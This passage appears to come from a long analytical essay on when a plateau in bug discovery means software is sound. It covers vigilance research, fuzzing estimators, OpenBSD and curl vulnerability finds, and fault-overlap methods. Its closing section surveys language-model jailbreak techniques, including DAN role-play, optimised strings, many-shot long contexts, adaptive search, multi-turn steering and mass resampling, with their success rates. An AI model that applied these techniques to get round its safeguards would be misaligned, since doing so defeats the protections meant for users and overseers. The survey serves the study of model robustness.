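With d′ = 2.5 and c = 0, the searcher misses about 11 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 11 per cent of the other images. If c rises to 0.7, misses rise to 29 per cent and false alarms fall to 3 per cent. Because d′ is unchanged, the searcher can still tell targets from other images as well as before, but needs stronger evidence to report one.

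*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the effect comes mostly from a higher threshold for reporting a target. The threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. People searching for rare targets also tend to give up sooner.

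Inattention may contribute as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were positive. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in routine work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the single session.

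The effect doesn't appear in every task, however. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

### Could this flatten a discovery curve?

None of these experiments involved software testers, so applying their results to software testing is an inference. The inference is most plausible where a person has to judge whether something is wrong, as in reading code or checking a program's output. A fuzzer that detects crashes applies the same criterion after a week without any, although the people who sort its reports might lower their standards.

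Program A, which started with 100 faults, shows roughly how much the effect could matter. On day 40 it has about 14 faults left, and its testers are finding 0.7 a day. If their miss rate then rose from 7 to 30 per cent, as in the tool experiment, they would find about a quarter fewer, or 0.5 a day. Fixing faults reduces the rate much more, by a factor of twenty over 60 days.

A larger effect could mislead the manager. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a search game spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If detection in program A fell by the same proportion on day 40, the testers would find only 0.2 faults a day, below the manager's threshold of 0.25. The manager would approve the release with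 14 faults remaining, instead of waiting until day 60, when 5 would remain.

How strongly the effect would apply to testers depends partly on the feedback they get about their mistakes. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people were told after every trial whether they were right, so laboratory results may overstate the effect in workplaces that give little feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more things as targets when targets become rare. A tester who did this might report trivial oddities as defects and keep the discovery curve rising artificially. Testers usually find out quickly when developers reject a report, but may hear about a missed fault only after a customer complains. This uneven feedback could make them more cautious about reporting, though it differs from the feedback in the experiments.

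### What a departing tester takes away

Replacing testers can also mean losing knowledge that helps find defects. In another study, Mäntylä and Itkonen had testers think aloud as they worked, and found that the testers relied on their knowledge of the product and its field to decide whether a result was wrong. Without that knowledge, they would have missed many defects. A newcomer could run a payroll program with the right input and still accept a wrong tax deduction because the number looks reasonable.

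When someone with that knowledge leaves, the team can lose the ability to find some faults, even though the written tests stay the same. The discovery rate then drops, and the product looks better than it is. The think-aloud study supports this explanation but does not measure how much quality falls after a departure, because it did not follow a team through one.

The evidence for the four effects is therefore uneven. The student experiments and the bounty records measure the contribution of additional people fairly directly. The drop in attention when targets are rare is well measured, but in other kinds of work, and it differs from tiredness after long hours. Habituation is harder to isolate. The jEdit students who stalled at about 11 defects may have grown used to the editor, or they may have been unlikely to find the rest from the start. Beizer wrote from experience as a practitioner,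 but mainly about the habits of programmers, not testers.

### Rotating people and methods separately

A team can learn more about its own plateau by changing one thing at a time, running every trial on the same version of the product, and comparing the number of defects found per hour.

| Trial | What a rise in finds would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| The same testers return after a break and use the same method | They were tired or inattentive |
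| New testers use the same method | The old testers had become habituated or had blind spots of their own |
| The same testers use a new method | The old method was saturated |
| The old testers review recordings of the new testers' work | The new testers lack the knowledge to recognise some failures |

The trial with rested testers is worth running because people can miss things at random. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes earlier work in which people missed 5 to 10 per cent of clearly visible letters. In that work, missing a letter once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. If testers miss failures in the same way, a second look by the same person will catch most of them, but it won't help when the person doesn't know that what they are seeing is a failure.

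New testers should work separately from the old ones, at least at first. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Having two people search together failed. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but it also increased false alarms.

A test team could imitate those bursts by planting known faults, but this may not help testers find other kinds of fault. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, inserting known targets helped people mostly with targets of the same type. Planting faults may also be no better than having a second person check the same work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

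Rotation trials need time because a team on a plateau finds so few faults. Suppose a tester finds one fault every four days on average, and a replacement using the same method finds five in ten days. That is twice the expected 2.5, but chance alone would produce five or more about 11 per cent of the time. If the replacement finds ten in twenty days, the probability drops to about 3 per cent, and the team has better reason to credit the change of tester.

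## When has a plateau meant that the product was sound?

A team that changes its testers and its methods and still finds nothing has some reason to think the product is sound. "Sound" could mean that few faults remain, or that the remaining faults rarely cause a failure. The second is easier to establish, and most customers care about it more.

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM modelled software problems as random events, with each defect causing failures at its own rate. In his model, most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from removing a small number of high-rate defects, which turn up early in a product's life. Fixes can also introduce new errors, so he thought that once a program had seen some hundreds of months of use, a typical user should leave most newly found defects alone until they caused trouble.

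On day 60, program B had 65 faults left and program A had 5. Suppose each fault in B would cause a failure once in 1,000 years of use, and each fault in A once a month. A customer using B would see a failure about every 15 years, while a customer using A would see more than one a week. B would be the more reliable product despite having thirteen times as many faults. If B had 10,000 customers, though, its supplier would still receive nearly two failure reports a day.

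### A limit on the failure rate

Long use limits how often a program can fail, even if nobody knows how hard its remaining faults are to trigger. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived the limit as follows. Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour, and developers remove it the first time it causes one. The probability that the fault survives t hours of use is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is

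λe^(−λt).

If λ is high, developers have almost certainly removed the fault by then. If λ is low, the fault probably remains but hardly matters. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λt)(1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. Substituting that value gives a maximum contribution of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. If the program started with N faults, its expected failure rate after t hours is therefore at most

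N/(et).

The table shows the contribution of a single fault after 10,000 hours of use.

| Average time between failures from the fault | Chance that the fault is still there | Expected failures per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

A program that started with 100 faults would therefore fail, on average, no more than about once in 272 hours. This figure is cautious because it assumes that all 100 faults have exactly the worst rate. If their rates were spread evenly across five orders of magnitude, Bishop and Bloomfield's formula would give about one failure in 1,150 hours. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they later obtained a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution.

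An analyst cannot get N from the discovery curve and has to estimate it another way, for instance from the size of the program. A wrong estimate has a limited effect on the guarantee. If the program had 400 faults instead of 100, the guaranteed average time between failures would drop from 272 hours to 68.

Doubling the hours of use only halves the limit. To guarantee no more than one failure in ten years, the 100-fault program would need about 3.2 million hours of use, or 368 years. No test team can provide that, but 10,000 customers running the program continuously could do so in about two weeks if they reported every failure and all received every fix. A lack of new failures is therefore much more reassuring for a widely used program than for one that only its testers have run.

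### Where the limit applies

The derivation assumes that developers repair each fault correctly after its first failure, which may not quite hold in practice. If developers need to see *d* failures before they can fix a fault, the limit rises to Nd/(et). A bad repair may add a new fault, but with continued use, nearly the same limit comes to apply to that fault.

The more demanding condition is that the mix of inputs stays the same. A fault's failure rate is the total probability, per unit of time, of the inputs that trigger it, so it depends on how people use the program. Engineers call the distribution of inputs and conditions in actual use the operational profile. If testing doesn't match it, hours of testing provide little evidence about faults that only customers' inputs would trigger.

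Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several records. In an experiment whose test inputs followed a known, stable distribution, most times between failures were longer than the guaranteed minimum. Only one fell far short, and it came from a fault that developers had introduced during a repair.

The Tropico-R telephone exchange at first ran more than ten times as long between failures as required, probably because the early validation tests differed from real use. Failures became more frequent after long use, apparently as the supplier installed exchanges with new configurations or patterns of use.

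An attacker can deliberately supply input that ordinary use almost never produces. The FFmpeg fault that needed 65,536 slices in one video frame almost never caused a failure in ordinary use, but someone who builds such a video can trigger it every time. Millions of hours of ordinary viewing can show that customers will seldom see a crash, but not that the program can withstand an attack.

### A compiler with a proof

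The C compiler CompCert is a stronger case because the plateau in testing agreed with proofs about the code. Csmith found bugs only in the parts that CompCert's developers had not proved correct.

The campaign found no bugs in the proved parts of CompCert. This was informative because the same campaign had found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM. A fault in the proved parts would have had to escape both the proof and the tests. The comparison is slightly uneven, since CompCert attempts fewer optimisations and so has fewer places for such bugs.

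### OpenBSD's original vulnerabilities

Most software has no such proof, and researchers have disagreed about whether years of finding and fixing vulnerabilities make it more secure. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* looked for a decline in that rate in OpenBSD, whose developers had long given priority to security.

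They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and followed reports for seven and a half years. They traced each vulnerability back to the version that introduced it so that new code wouldn't obscure the trend. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported, 87 were already in version 2.3. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second (the published halves add up to one fewer than the total). A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

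Ozment and Schechter then tried seven reliability growth models, only one of which fitted and predicted the data acceptably. According to that model, the expected rate of reports fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6 per cent of the original vulnerabilities, which implies about 40 remained.

The study could not measure search effort because, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledged, vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. If experts had lost interest in OpenBSD, reports would have fallen anyway, as they did in program C. The decline was also slow, since half of the original vulnerabilities reported during the study took more than two and a half years to find.

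Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities, of which 114 came to light after the first study, and found that the number per million lines of code fell in almost every release. But people had had less time to find vulnerabilities in the latest releases, so some of the apparent improvement may disappear as more come to light. Shi and colleagues noted this problem, which matters because about one in ten OpenBSD vulnerabilities had lasted more than seven years before developers released a fix.

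In 2026, Mythos Preview found a remote crash in OpenBSD code from 1998. The code may have been added slightly too late for version 2.3, but the fault was there for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it for another two decades. This is consistent with their findings, because they estimated that nearly a third of the original vulnerabilities were still undiscovered.

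It does weaken the inference that OpenBSD had become much safer from attack. The estimate of 40 came from a growth model fitted to reports from 1998 to 2005. Like the forecast for Tandem's Release 1, it therefore covers only what the existing methods would eventually have found. The falling number of reports is decent evidence that vulnerabilities were becoming harder to find with the methods of the time, assuming people kept looking about as hard.

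### One finding in curl

In May 2026, curl looked like a well-tested program in which a powerful new tool, Mythos Preview, had found almost nothing. Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and it has more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the tool had found only one vulnerability.

The model had examined 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？*, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned. The model also reported about 20 ordinary bugs, with few false alarms.

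In Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, Stenberg said he didn't know enough to explain why the model had found so many more vulnerabilities in Firefox than in curl. The article noted that Firefox is much larger and that Mozilla may have scanned it many more times. Other AI tools had also already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were probably gone.

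But curl was not on a plateau. A month earlier, Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* had reported that vulnerability reports were arriving about once a day, roughly twice as often as in 2025. Most did not lead to a confirmed vulnerability, but many more confirmed vulnerabilities soon followed.

| Date in 2026 | Search or release | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | First Mythos Preview scan | 1 |
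| June | Next curl release | 18, including the one from May |
| 14 October | Release of curl 8.23.0 | 22 |
| 24 October | Awaiting a fix or release | 13 |
| November | First scan by Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 |

SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* gives the June figure, and Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* gives the mid-October one. Together, those two releases fixed 40 vulnerabilities. Curl had published 188 between its first version in 1996 and the Mythos scan, according to Security.NL's *AI-model Mythos ontdekt low severity kwetsbaarheid in Curl*.

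More searching explains part of the rise. AISLE (2026), a company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, said that Stenberg's announcement had prompted a wave of research. Stenberg had expected people to run more AI tools on curl to prove him wrong, and he welcomed the extra reports. By late October, about ten reports were arriving each day, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

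Extra effort doesn't explain why the May scan missed so much. One of the vulnerabilities fixed in June was 25 years old, so it must have been in the code that Mythos Preview examined. In late May, Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden* quoted Stenberg as saying that other AI tools had found the new vulnerabilities. One scan by a strong model was apparently poor evidence that few vulnerabilities remained. Stenberg never claimed otherwise; in *The pressure* (2026), he credited the low yield to decades of careful work but said that curl still had security problems.

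The later finds do suggest that curl is reliable in ordinary use. Of the 18 vulnerabilities in June, 14 were low severity and four were medium. In November, the OSS Scanner reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the project accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and four were not bugs. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the count would have been higher under its earlier rules.

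Stenberg observed that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into. Adams's model would predict roughly this for a program with so many users, because the faults that often cause trouble should have been found long ago. But attackers don't have to use curl the way ordinary users do. One of the 22 vulnerabilities fixed in October was serious enough that the project released the new version several weeks early.

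## Can the two kinds of plateau be told apart before a new method arrives?

Curl's May scan looked reassuring until other tools found dozens more vulnerabilities. A manager would like to know sooner whether a plateau means that few faults remain or that the method has found nearly all it can. Testers can get some evidence from details the discovery curve omits, such as how often each fault turned up and who found it. These details can show that the current tests still have plenty to find, but they can't rule out faults that every method used so far would miss.

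### Faults seen only once

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on estimating the chance of an event that nobody has yet observed. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* connects the idea to their wartime attack on the German navy's Enigma ciphers. In testing, if f₁ faults have each appeared in exactly one of n random tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new fault is about

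f₁/n.

If exactly five faults have appeared only once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test will reveal a new fault is about one in 2,000. If every known fault has appeared dozens of times, the method has probably found nearly all the faults it can find.

To see why this works, suppose that a random test triggers fault *i* with probability pᵢ. The next test reveals that fault for the first time only if all n earlier tests missed it. The expected number of new faults in the next test is therefore the sum, over all faults, of

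pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The expected number of faults seen exactly once is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives almost the same expression as the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Each term lacks one factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for a rare fault.

A fault the method cannot find has a pᵢ of zero, so it adds nothing to either sum. Programs A and B would give the same Good–Turing estimate on day 60, although B has 60 more faults. Like the product *pa*, the estimate covers only faults the current tests could find.

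The formula also needs repeat reports, which people counting distinct faults normally discard. If developers repair each fault as soon as it appears, it can't appear again, so every fault looks rare. A team that wants to use Good–Turing estimation should keep testing an unrepaired copy of the program.

### Estimating the risk when nothing has crashed

A fuzzer that has found no bugs has an f₁ of zero, which would make the estimated chance of finding one zero too. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) avoided this by counting the paths that inputs take through the code, as well as crashes. He treated each path as a species and each input as an animal caught in a survey, then used ecologists' methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If a new bug would show up as a new species, the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug, which Böhme calls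 the residual risk.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, and found no crashes. Chao1, a formula from ecology, estimates the total number of species by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. The first two totals below are calculated from his counts.

| Running time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
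| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | About 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,090 | 95 | 42 | About 5,200 |
| 1 week | 973 million | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | 5,408 |

At 12 hours, the Good–Turing estimate was one new path per 142,000 inputs, or one every minute and a half. By 24 hours, it was one per 1.3 million inputs, or one every 15 minutes. Judging by AFL's display, discovery would have seemed to be speeding up, because the last new path had appeared 18 minutes before the first reading and only 31 seconds before the second. A single gap between new paths varies too much to be of much use.

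The estimated total was less reliable. Böhme suggested that a tester might reasonably stop after 24 hours, when AFL had apparently found about 98 per cent of the paths. But by the end of the week, it had found almost 200 more paths than the total estimated at 24 hours.

Böhme was responding to an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that a fuzzer's failure to find a vulnerability, even over a year, provides no confidence that none exists. He described his estimate as a statistical guarantee, but it covers only the next input from the same fuzzer. He acknowledged in a footnote that all such claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and mutation rules. Even if the estimate were very low and perfectly accurate, the FFmpeg fault that needed 65,536 slices could remain in the code, and an attacker, who doesn't pick inputs at random, could trigger it.

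### When the fuzzer changes its own odds

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the chance of triggering each fault stays the same. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption by mutating inputs that reached new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias and presents estimators to correct for it.

If a program checks a 32-bit number one byte at a time and crashes on only one value, a fuzzer's chance of hitting that value rises from one in 4.3 billion to one in 256 once the fuzzer has three bytes right and is altering the fourth. Earlier tests give little warning of this change. On libjpeg-turbo, the forecast after ten minutes was that 71.7 per cent of statements would have been executed five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent.

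The formula can also overestimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which the hundredth test enters a rarely visited section and executes about a thousand blocks of code for the first time. The number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. This happens because the formula counts each block as a separate discovery, even though the blocks were bound to appear together.

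Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such block. The example has three such tests, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this cut the typical error by four-fifths. A tester who stopped when the estimated risk fell below a chosen limit would waste about a seventh as much time.

### False peaks

Reachable coverage is the total amount of code that a fuzzer could execute if it ran without limit. A tester who knew this total could tell how far a run had progressed. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues tested seven ways of estimating it. On five small programs, where they could establish the true figure, most of the estimators came within about 15 per cent of it after an initial period and then improved.

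Results on six larger programs were much worse. The table compares the estimates after one day with the coverage that the fuzzer AFL++ reached after a week, averaged over 30 runs.

| Program | Blocks covered after a day | Range of the seven estimates | Blocks covered after a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
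| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |

On five of the six programs, the fuzzer passed even the highest estimate within the week. On gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven estimators implied after a day that nothing was left to reach. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks".

Adaptive bias can't be the whole explanation. Liyanage and colleagues also drew simulated inputs from a fixed distribution based on each week's results, which removed the bias and gave every program a known limit. The estimators still gave almost no information about that limit until the simulated run was about a tenth of the way to it. After that, they soon came within 3 per cent of it. So if a fuzzer needed 30 days to reach everything it could, a tester might get a good estimate after about three days, but would have difficulty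 knowing when that point had been reached.

A coverage curve can look flat while coverage is still growing. Liyanage and colleagues plotted week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs on a logarithmic time scale, where each step multiplies the running time by ten. Only one program showed any sign of levelling off. On most of the others, each tenfold increase in time added a similar amount of coverage, growth that looked flat on an ordinary time axis. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should justify how long they run a fuzzer instead of relying on customary limits such as 24 hours.

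Two research teams have since published plans for stricter checks, but no results. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose generating large artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. They also plan to check whether estimates for real programs change when the same inputs are grouped into intervals of 5, 15 or 60 minutes, which in theory should make no difference.

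The second plan tests a proposed rule for when to trust an estimate. Under the rule, adaptive bias is negligible once the number of code elements seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, intend to run fuzzers with and without coverage feedback and check whether the two estimates agree at that point. Böhme's 24-hour reading had 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice, so applying the rule would have correctly ruled out trusting its total, though this is only one case.

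If these checks succeed, testers will be able to estimate the limit for a particular fuzzer and set of starting files. An estimate made for solc before 14 May would still have left out most of what the new starting files made reachable.

### Coverage and bugs can saturate separately

Groce and Regehr recommend watching new coverage and new bugs together, which gives four combinations.

| New coverage? | New bugs? | What is probably happening | What to do |
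| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The method is still productive | Continue |
| No | Yes | The coverage measure is too crude to register useful exploration | Continue, and don't use coverage to decide when to stop |
| Yes | No | The fuzzer is exploring uninteresting code, such as ways to reject bad input | Exclude that code from the coverage measure |
| No | No | The method is saturated on both measures | Change the fuzzer or test something else |

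Csmith and YARPGen came close to the second combination, since they found many compiler bugs while adding almost nothing to the coverage of the existing tests. Coverage is still a useful guide on average. *Benchmarks Are Our Measure of Progress. Or Are They?* (Böhme, 2025) describes an experiment with ten fuzzers and 24 programs in which fuzzers that covered more code also tended to find more bugs. But when two fuzzers differed clearly in both coverage and bugs found, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on 10 to 15 per cent of programs.

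The last combination is the one that matters for a release, and it fits both program A and program B. It is also common. Liyanage and colleagues found that coverage had not risen in five months for 72 per cent of 138 projects in Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Mythos Preview later caused hundreds of crashes in projects from the same service, so at least some code in the service still had faults.

A team can check whether one run got stuck. *Developing and Evaluating Objective Termination Criteria for Random Testing* (2019) proposes running several independent sessions and stopping when all of them have covered the same code. In 36 experiments on Java applications, this rule generally stopped testing at or very near the saturation level. Groce and Regehr suggest that a team could compare the bugs found instead. If the sessions agree, the plateau is probably not due to bad luck in one of them. But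 they all use the same method, so they can all miss the same faults.

### Comparing what two methods find

Two different methods provide better evidence. Suppose that method A finds 40 faults and method B, working separately on the same version of the program, finds 30. If they have 24 faults in common, B found 60 per cent of the faults that A found. If B is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 faults are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 50. In general, the estimate is

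(faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both.

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. They mark and release a first catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

With an overlap of 24, the two methods have found 46 different faults and about four remain. With an overlap of only three, they have found 67 and the estimated total rises to 400. Each method's discovery curve could look just as flat in both cases. The higher estimate is much less precise, because chance can easily change a count as small as three. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 140 faults to nearly 2,000.

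Teams can spoil the comparison if, before B starts, they repair the faults that A found. B then can't find any of them, so the overlap is zero no matter how many faults there were in total.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the methods are independent, so that B is no more likely to find a fault because it is easy for A. But obvious faults are easy for almost everyone to find. In Mäntylä and Itkonen's jEdit experiment, the average overlap between two students with two hours each implies a total of about 19 defects, but the students together found about 54. The estimate was far too low because students tended to find the same obvious defects.

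Faults that neither method can detect have the same effect. Suppose a program has 400 faults, but 350 of them never cause a crash and both methods detect only crashes. Of the other 50, A finds 40 and B finds 30, including 24 that both find. The estimated total is 50 faults, and more testing with either method will never correct it.

The estimate can also be too high. If A specialises in timing faults and B in wrong calculations, they may overlap very little even when they have found every fault between them. An overlap of three could come from a program with 400 faults, or from one with 67, all already found. A low overlap is therefore a good reason to keep looking but a poor basis for an exact number. A high overlap is only weak evidence that the program is sound, unless the methods are very different.

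### Why dissimilar methods work better together

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) analysed such combinations in *Modeling the Effects of Combining Diverse Software Fault Detection Techniques*. Let q_A be the chance that method A misses a particular fault and q_B the chance that B misses it. Averaged over all the faults, the share that both miss is

average of q_A × average of q_B + covariance of q_A and q_B.

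The covariance is positive when the same faults tend to be hard for both methods and negative when each method tends to find the faults the other misses. If the team uses A twice, the covariance becomes the variance of q_A, which can't be negative. Repeating a method therefore never does better than two independent searches would, and does worse if some faults are harder for it than others.

Suppose A misses 10 per cent of one half of the faults and 90 per cent of the other half, or 50 per cent overall. Each method combined with A below also misses 50 per cent.

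| Combination | Share of faults missed by both searches |
| --- | --- |
| A used twice | 41% |
| A and a method that misses 50% of each half | 25% |
| A and a method with the opposite strengths | 9% |

A manager who judged each method by its overall success rate would see no difference between these choices. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that teams should use diverse methods as widely as possible. They illustrated their model with data from an experiment on railway signalling software.

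Their result also explains why the overlap formula can overestimate the number of faults. The best pair in the table has a negative covariance, so its two methods find fewer of the same faults than independent methods would. In a program with 100 faults, each method would find 50 but both would find only nine of the same ones, so the formula would give an estimate of about 278. A team that chooses its second method to find the most faults should therefore expect a less accurate estimate.

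### Planting faults

Another approach is fault seeding, in which the team plants known faults and counts how many the testers find. If the testers find 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 real ones, the team might assume that they have also found 80 per cent of the real faults, which would put the total number of real faults at 50.

This works only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. A programmer who has to plant 100 faults will probably make simple changes, such as replacing a "less than" with a "greater than", and will seldom reproduce a fault that requires two rare conditions. If the testers find real faults half as often as planted ones, the 40 real faults they found are 40 per cent of a total of 100. If they find them an eighth as often, those 40 are 10 per cent of 400.

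Programs can plant faults automatically by making small changes to the code, known as mutants. But *Mutation Analysis* (2022) notes that 10 to 40 per cent of mutants may behave exactly like the original program, so no test could detect them. Suppose testers miss 20 of 100 planted faults, and ten of those 20 are such mutants. The testers then found 80 of the 90 detectable faults, and the estimate of real faults falls from 50 to 45.

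Seeding is more useful for finding a blind spot than for counting faults. A team that tests only for crashes could plant the leap-year fault and see that nobody reports it. It could also put back faults that customers once found, which are likely to be more realistic than invented ones. Google's suite of programs with known vulnerabilities allows a similar check on fuzzers. But a team can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of or seen.

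### A procedure for a team on a plateau

A team can combine these checks in an order that starts with the cheapest.

1. Plot new faults against testing effort. If faults per hour are holding up, the team has slackened and should restore its hours.
2. Keep a copy of the current version without further repairs, and count repeat finds on it. If many faults have appeared only once, continue with the same method. If nearly all have appeared several times, it has little left to find.
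3. Give the same method to new testers, working separately. If they find many new faults, the plateau came partly from the people.
4. Introduce a method that differs in how it chooses tests or recognises failures, and preferably in both. A team that has relied on fuzzing for crashes might have someone read the code for wrong results. Running two similar fuzzers would be less informative.
5. Run the new method on the unrepaired copy as well, to check that it can find some known faults and to measure the overlap.
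6. For each new fault, record the hours spent, the age of the code and whether the old tests could ever have triggered and recognised it. These records help to distinguish wider reach from extra effort or new code.

The fourth step can give an answer quickly. In the earlier example, the second method, with its detection rate of 0.05 a day, should find about two faults in program A and 26 in program B in the ten days after day 60.

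If the new method finds nothing in those ten days, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than six or seven faults of that kind remain. That confidence depends on the detection rate, which the team has to estimate from how quickly the method finds known faults. It also covers only faults the method can find, so a team that expects determined attackers has reason to repeat the fourth step with a third method.

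## Did language models that resisted known jailbreaks resist the next kind?

Software teams usually have to build or buy each new testing method, but developers of language models get new ones from outsiders, who have kept inventing kinds of jailbreak since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Until about 2025, a model's resistance to one kind was usually weak evidence that it would resist the next. By 2026 the best-protected commercial models resisted most of the older kinds, although researchers still found ways to jailbreak them.

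### Six kinds of attack

The earliest jailbreaks asked a model to play a character who was exempt from its rules. Kumari, in *Explained*, gives the example of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which people tried on ChatGPT. In 2023 Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected such prompts and published their success rates. The table below covers the five kinds of attack that followed.

Andy Zou and colleagues tested optimised strings, sequences of characters that a program finds by trial and error. A team at Anthropic filled a model's context (all the text it takes into account) with invented examples of an assistant complying. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues used adaptive search, in which the attacker keeps revising an attack based on a particular model's responses. Nathaniel Li and colleagues had people steer a model over several turns of conversation. John Hughes and colleagues used mass resampling,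 which repeats a request thousands of times with small random changes.

| Kind of attack | Date | What had seemed resistant | Success of the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised strings | July 2023 | GPT-3.5, which complied with about 2% of the same requests when asked plainly | Over 80% |
| Long contexts | April 2024 | Claude 2, which optimised strings had beaten about 2% of the time | Failed with 5 examples, worked consistently with 256 |
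| Adaptive search | April 2024 | R2D2, whose makers had trained it against optimised strings | 100% |
| Multi-turn conversation | August 2024 | Defences that automated single-message attacks beat less than 10% of the time | Over 70% |
| Mass resampling | December 2024 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused most single attempts | 89% and 78% within 10,000 attempts |

The rows are not comparable because researchers chose different requests and different standards of success. *JailMeter* (2026) attributes unreliable measurements of success rates mainly to inconsistent criteria and to irrelevant material in the models' answers, which can mislead graders.

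Claude 2's record is the closest there is to a direct answer. The model resisted optimised strings almost completely, but nine months later its own developer showed that long contexts could defeat it. No number of short single messages could have revealed this weakness, just as Csmith could not find a bug in the comparison of two strings.

Mass resampling exposes failures that are reachable but rare. Suppose one variation of a request in 5,000 gets through. A tester who tries ten variations will almost certainly see ten refusals, but an attacker who tries 10,000 has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000).

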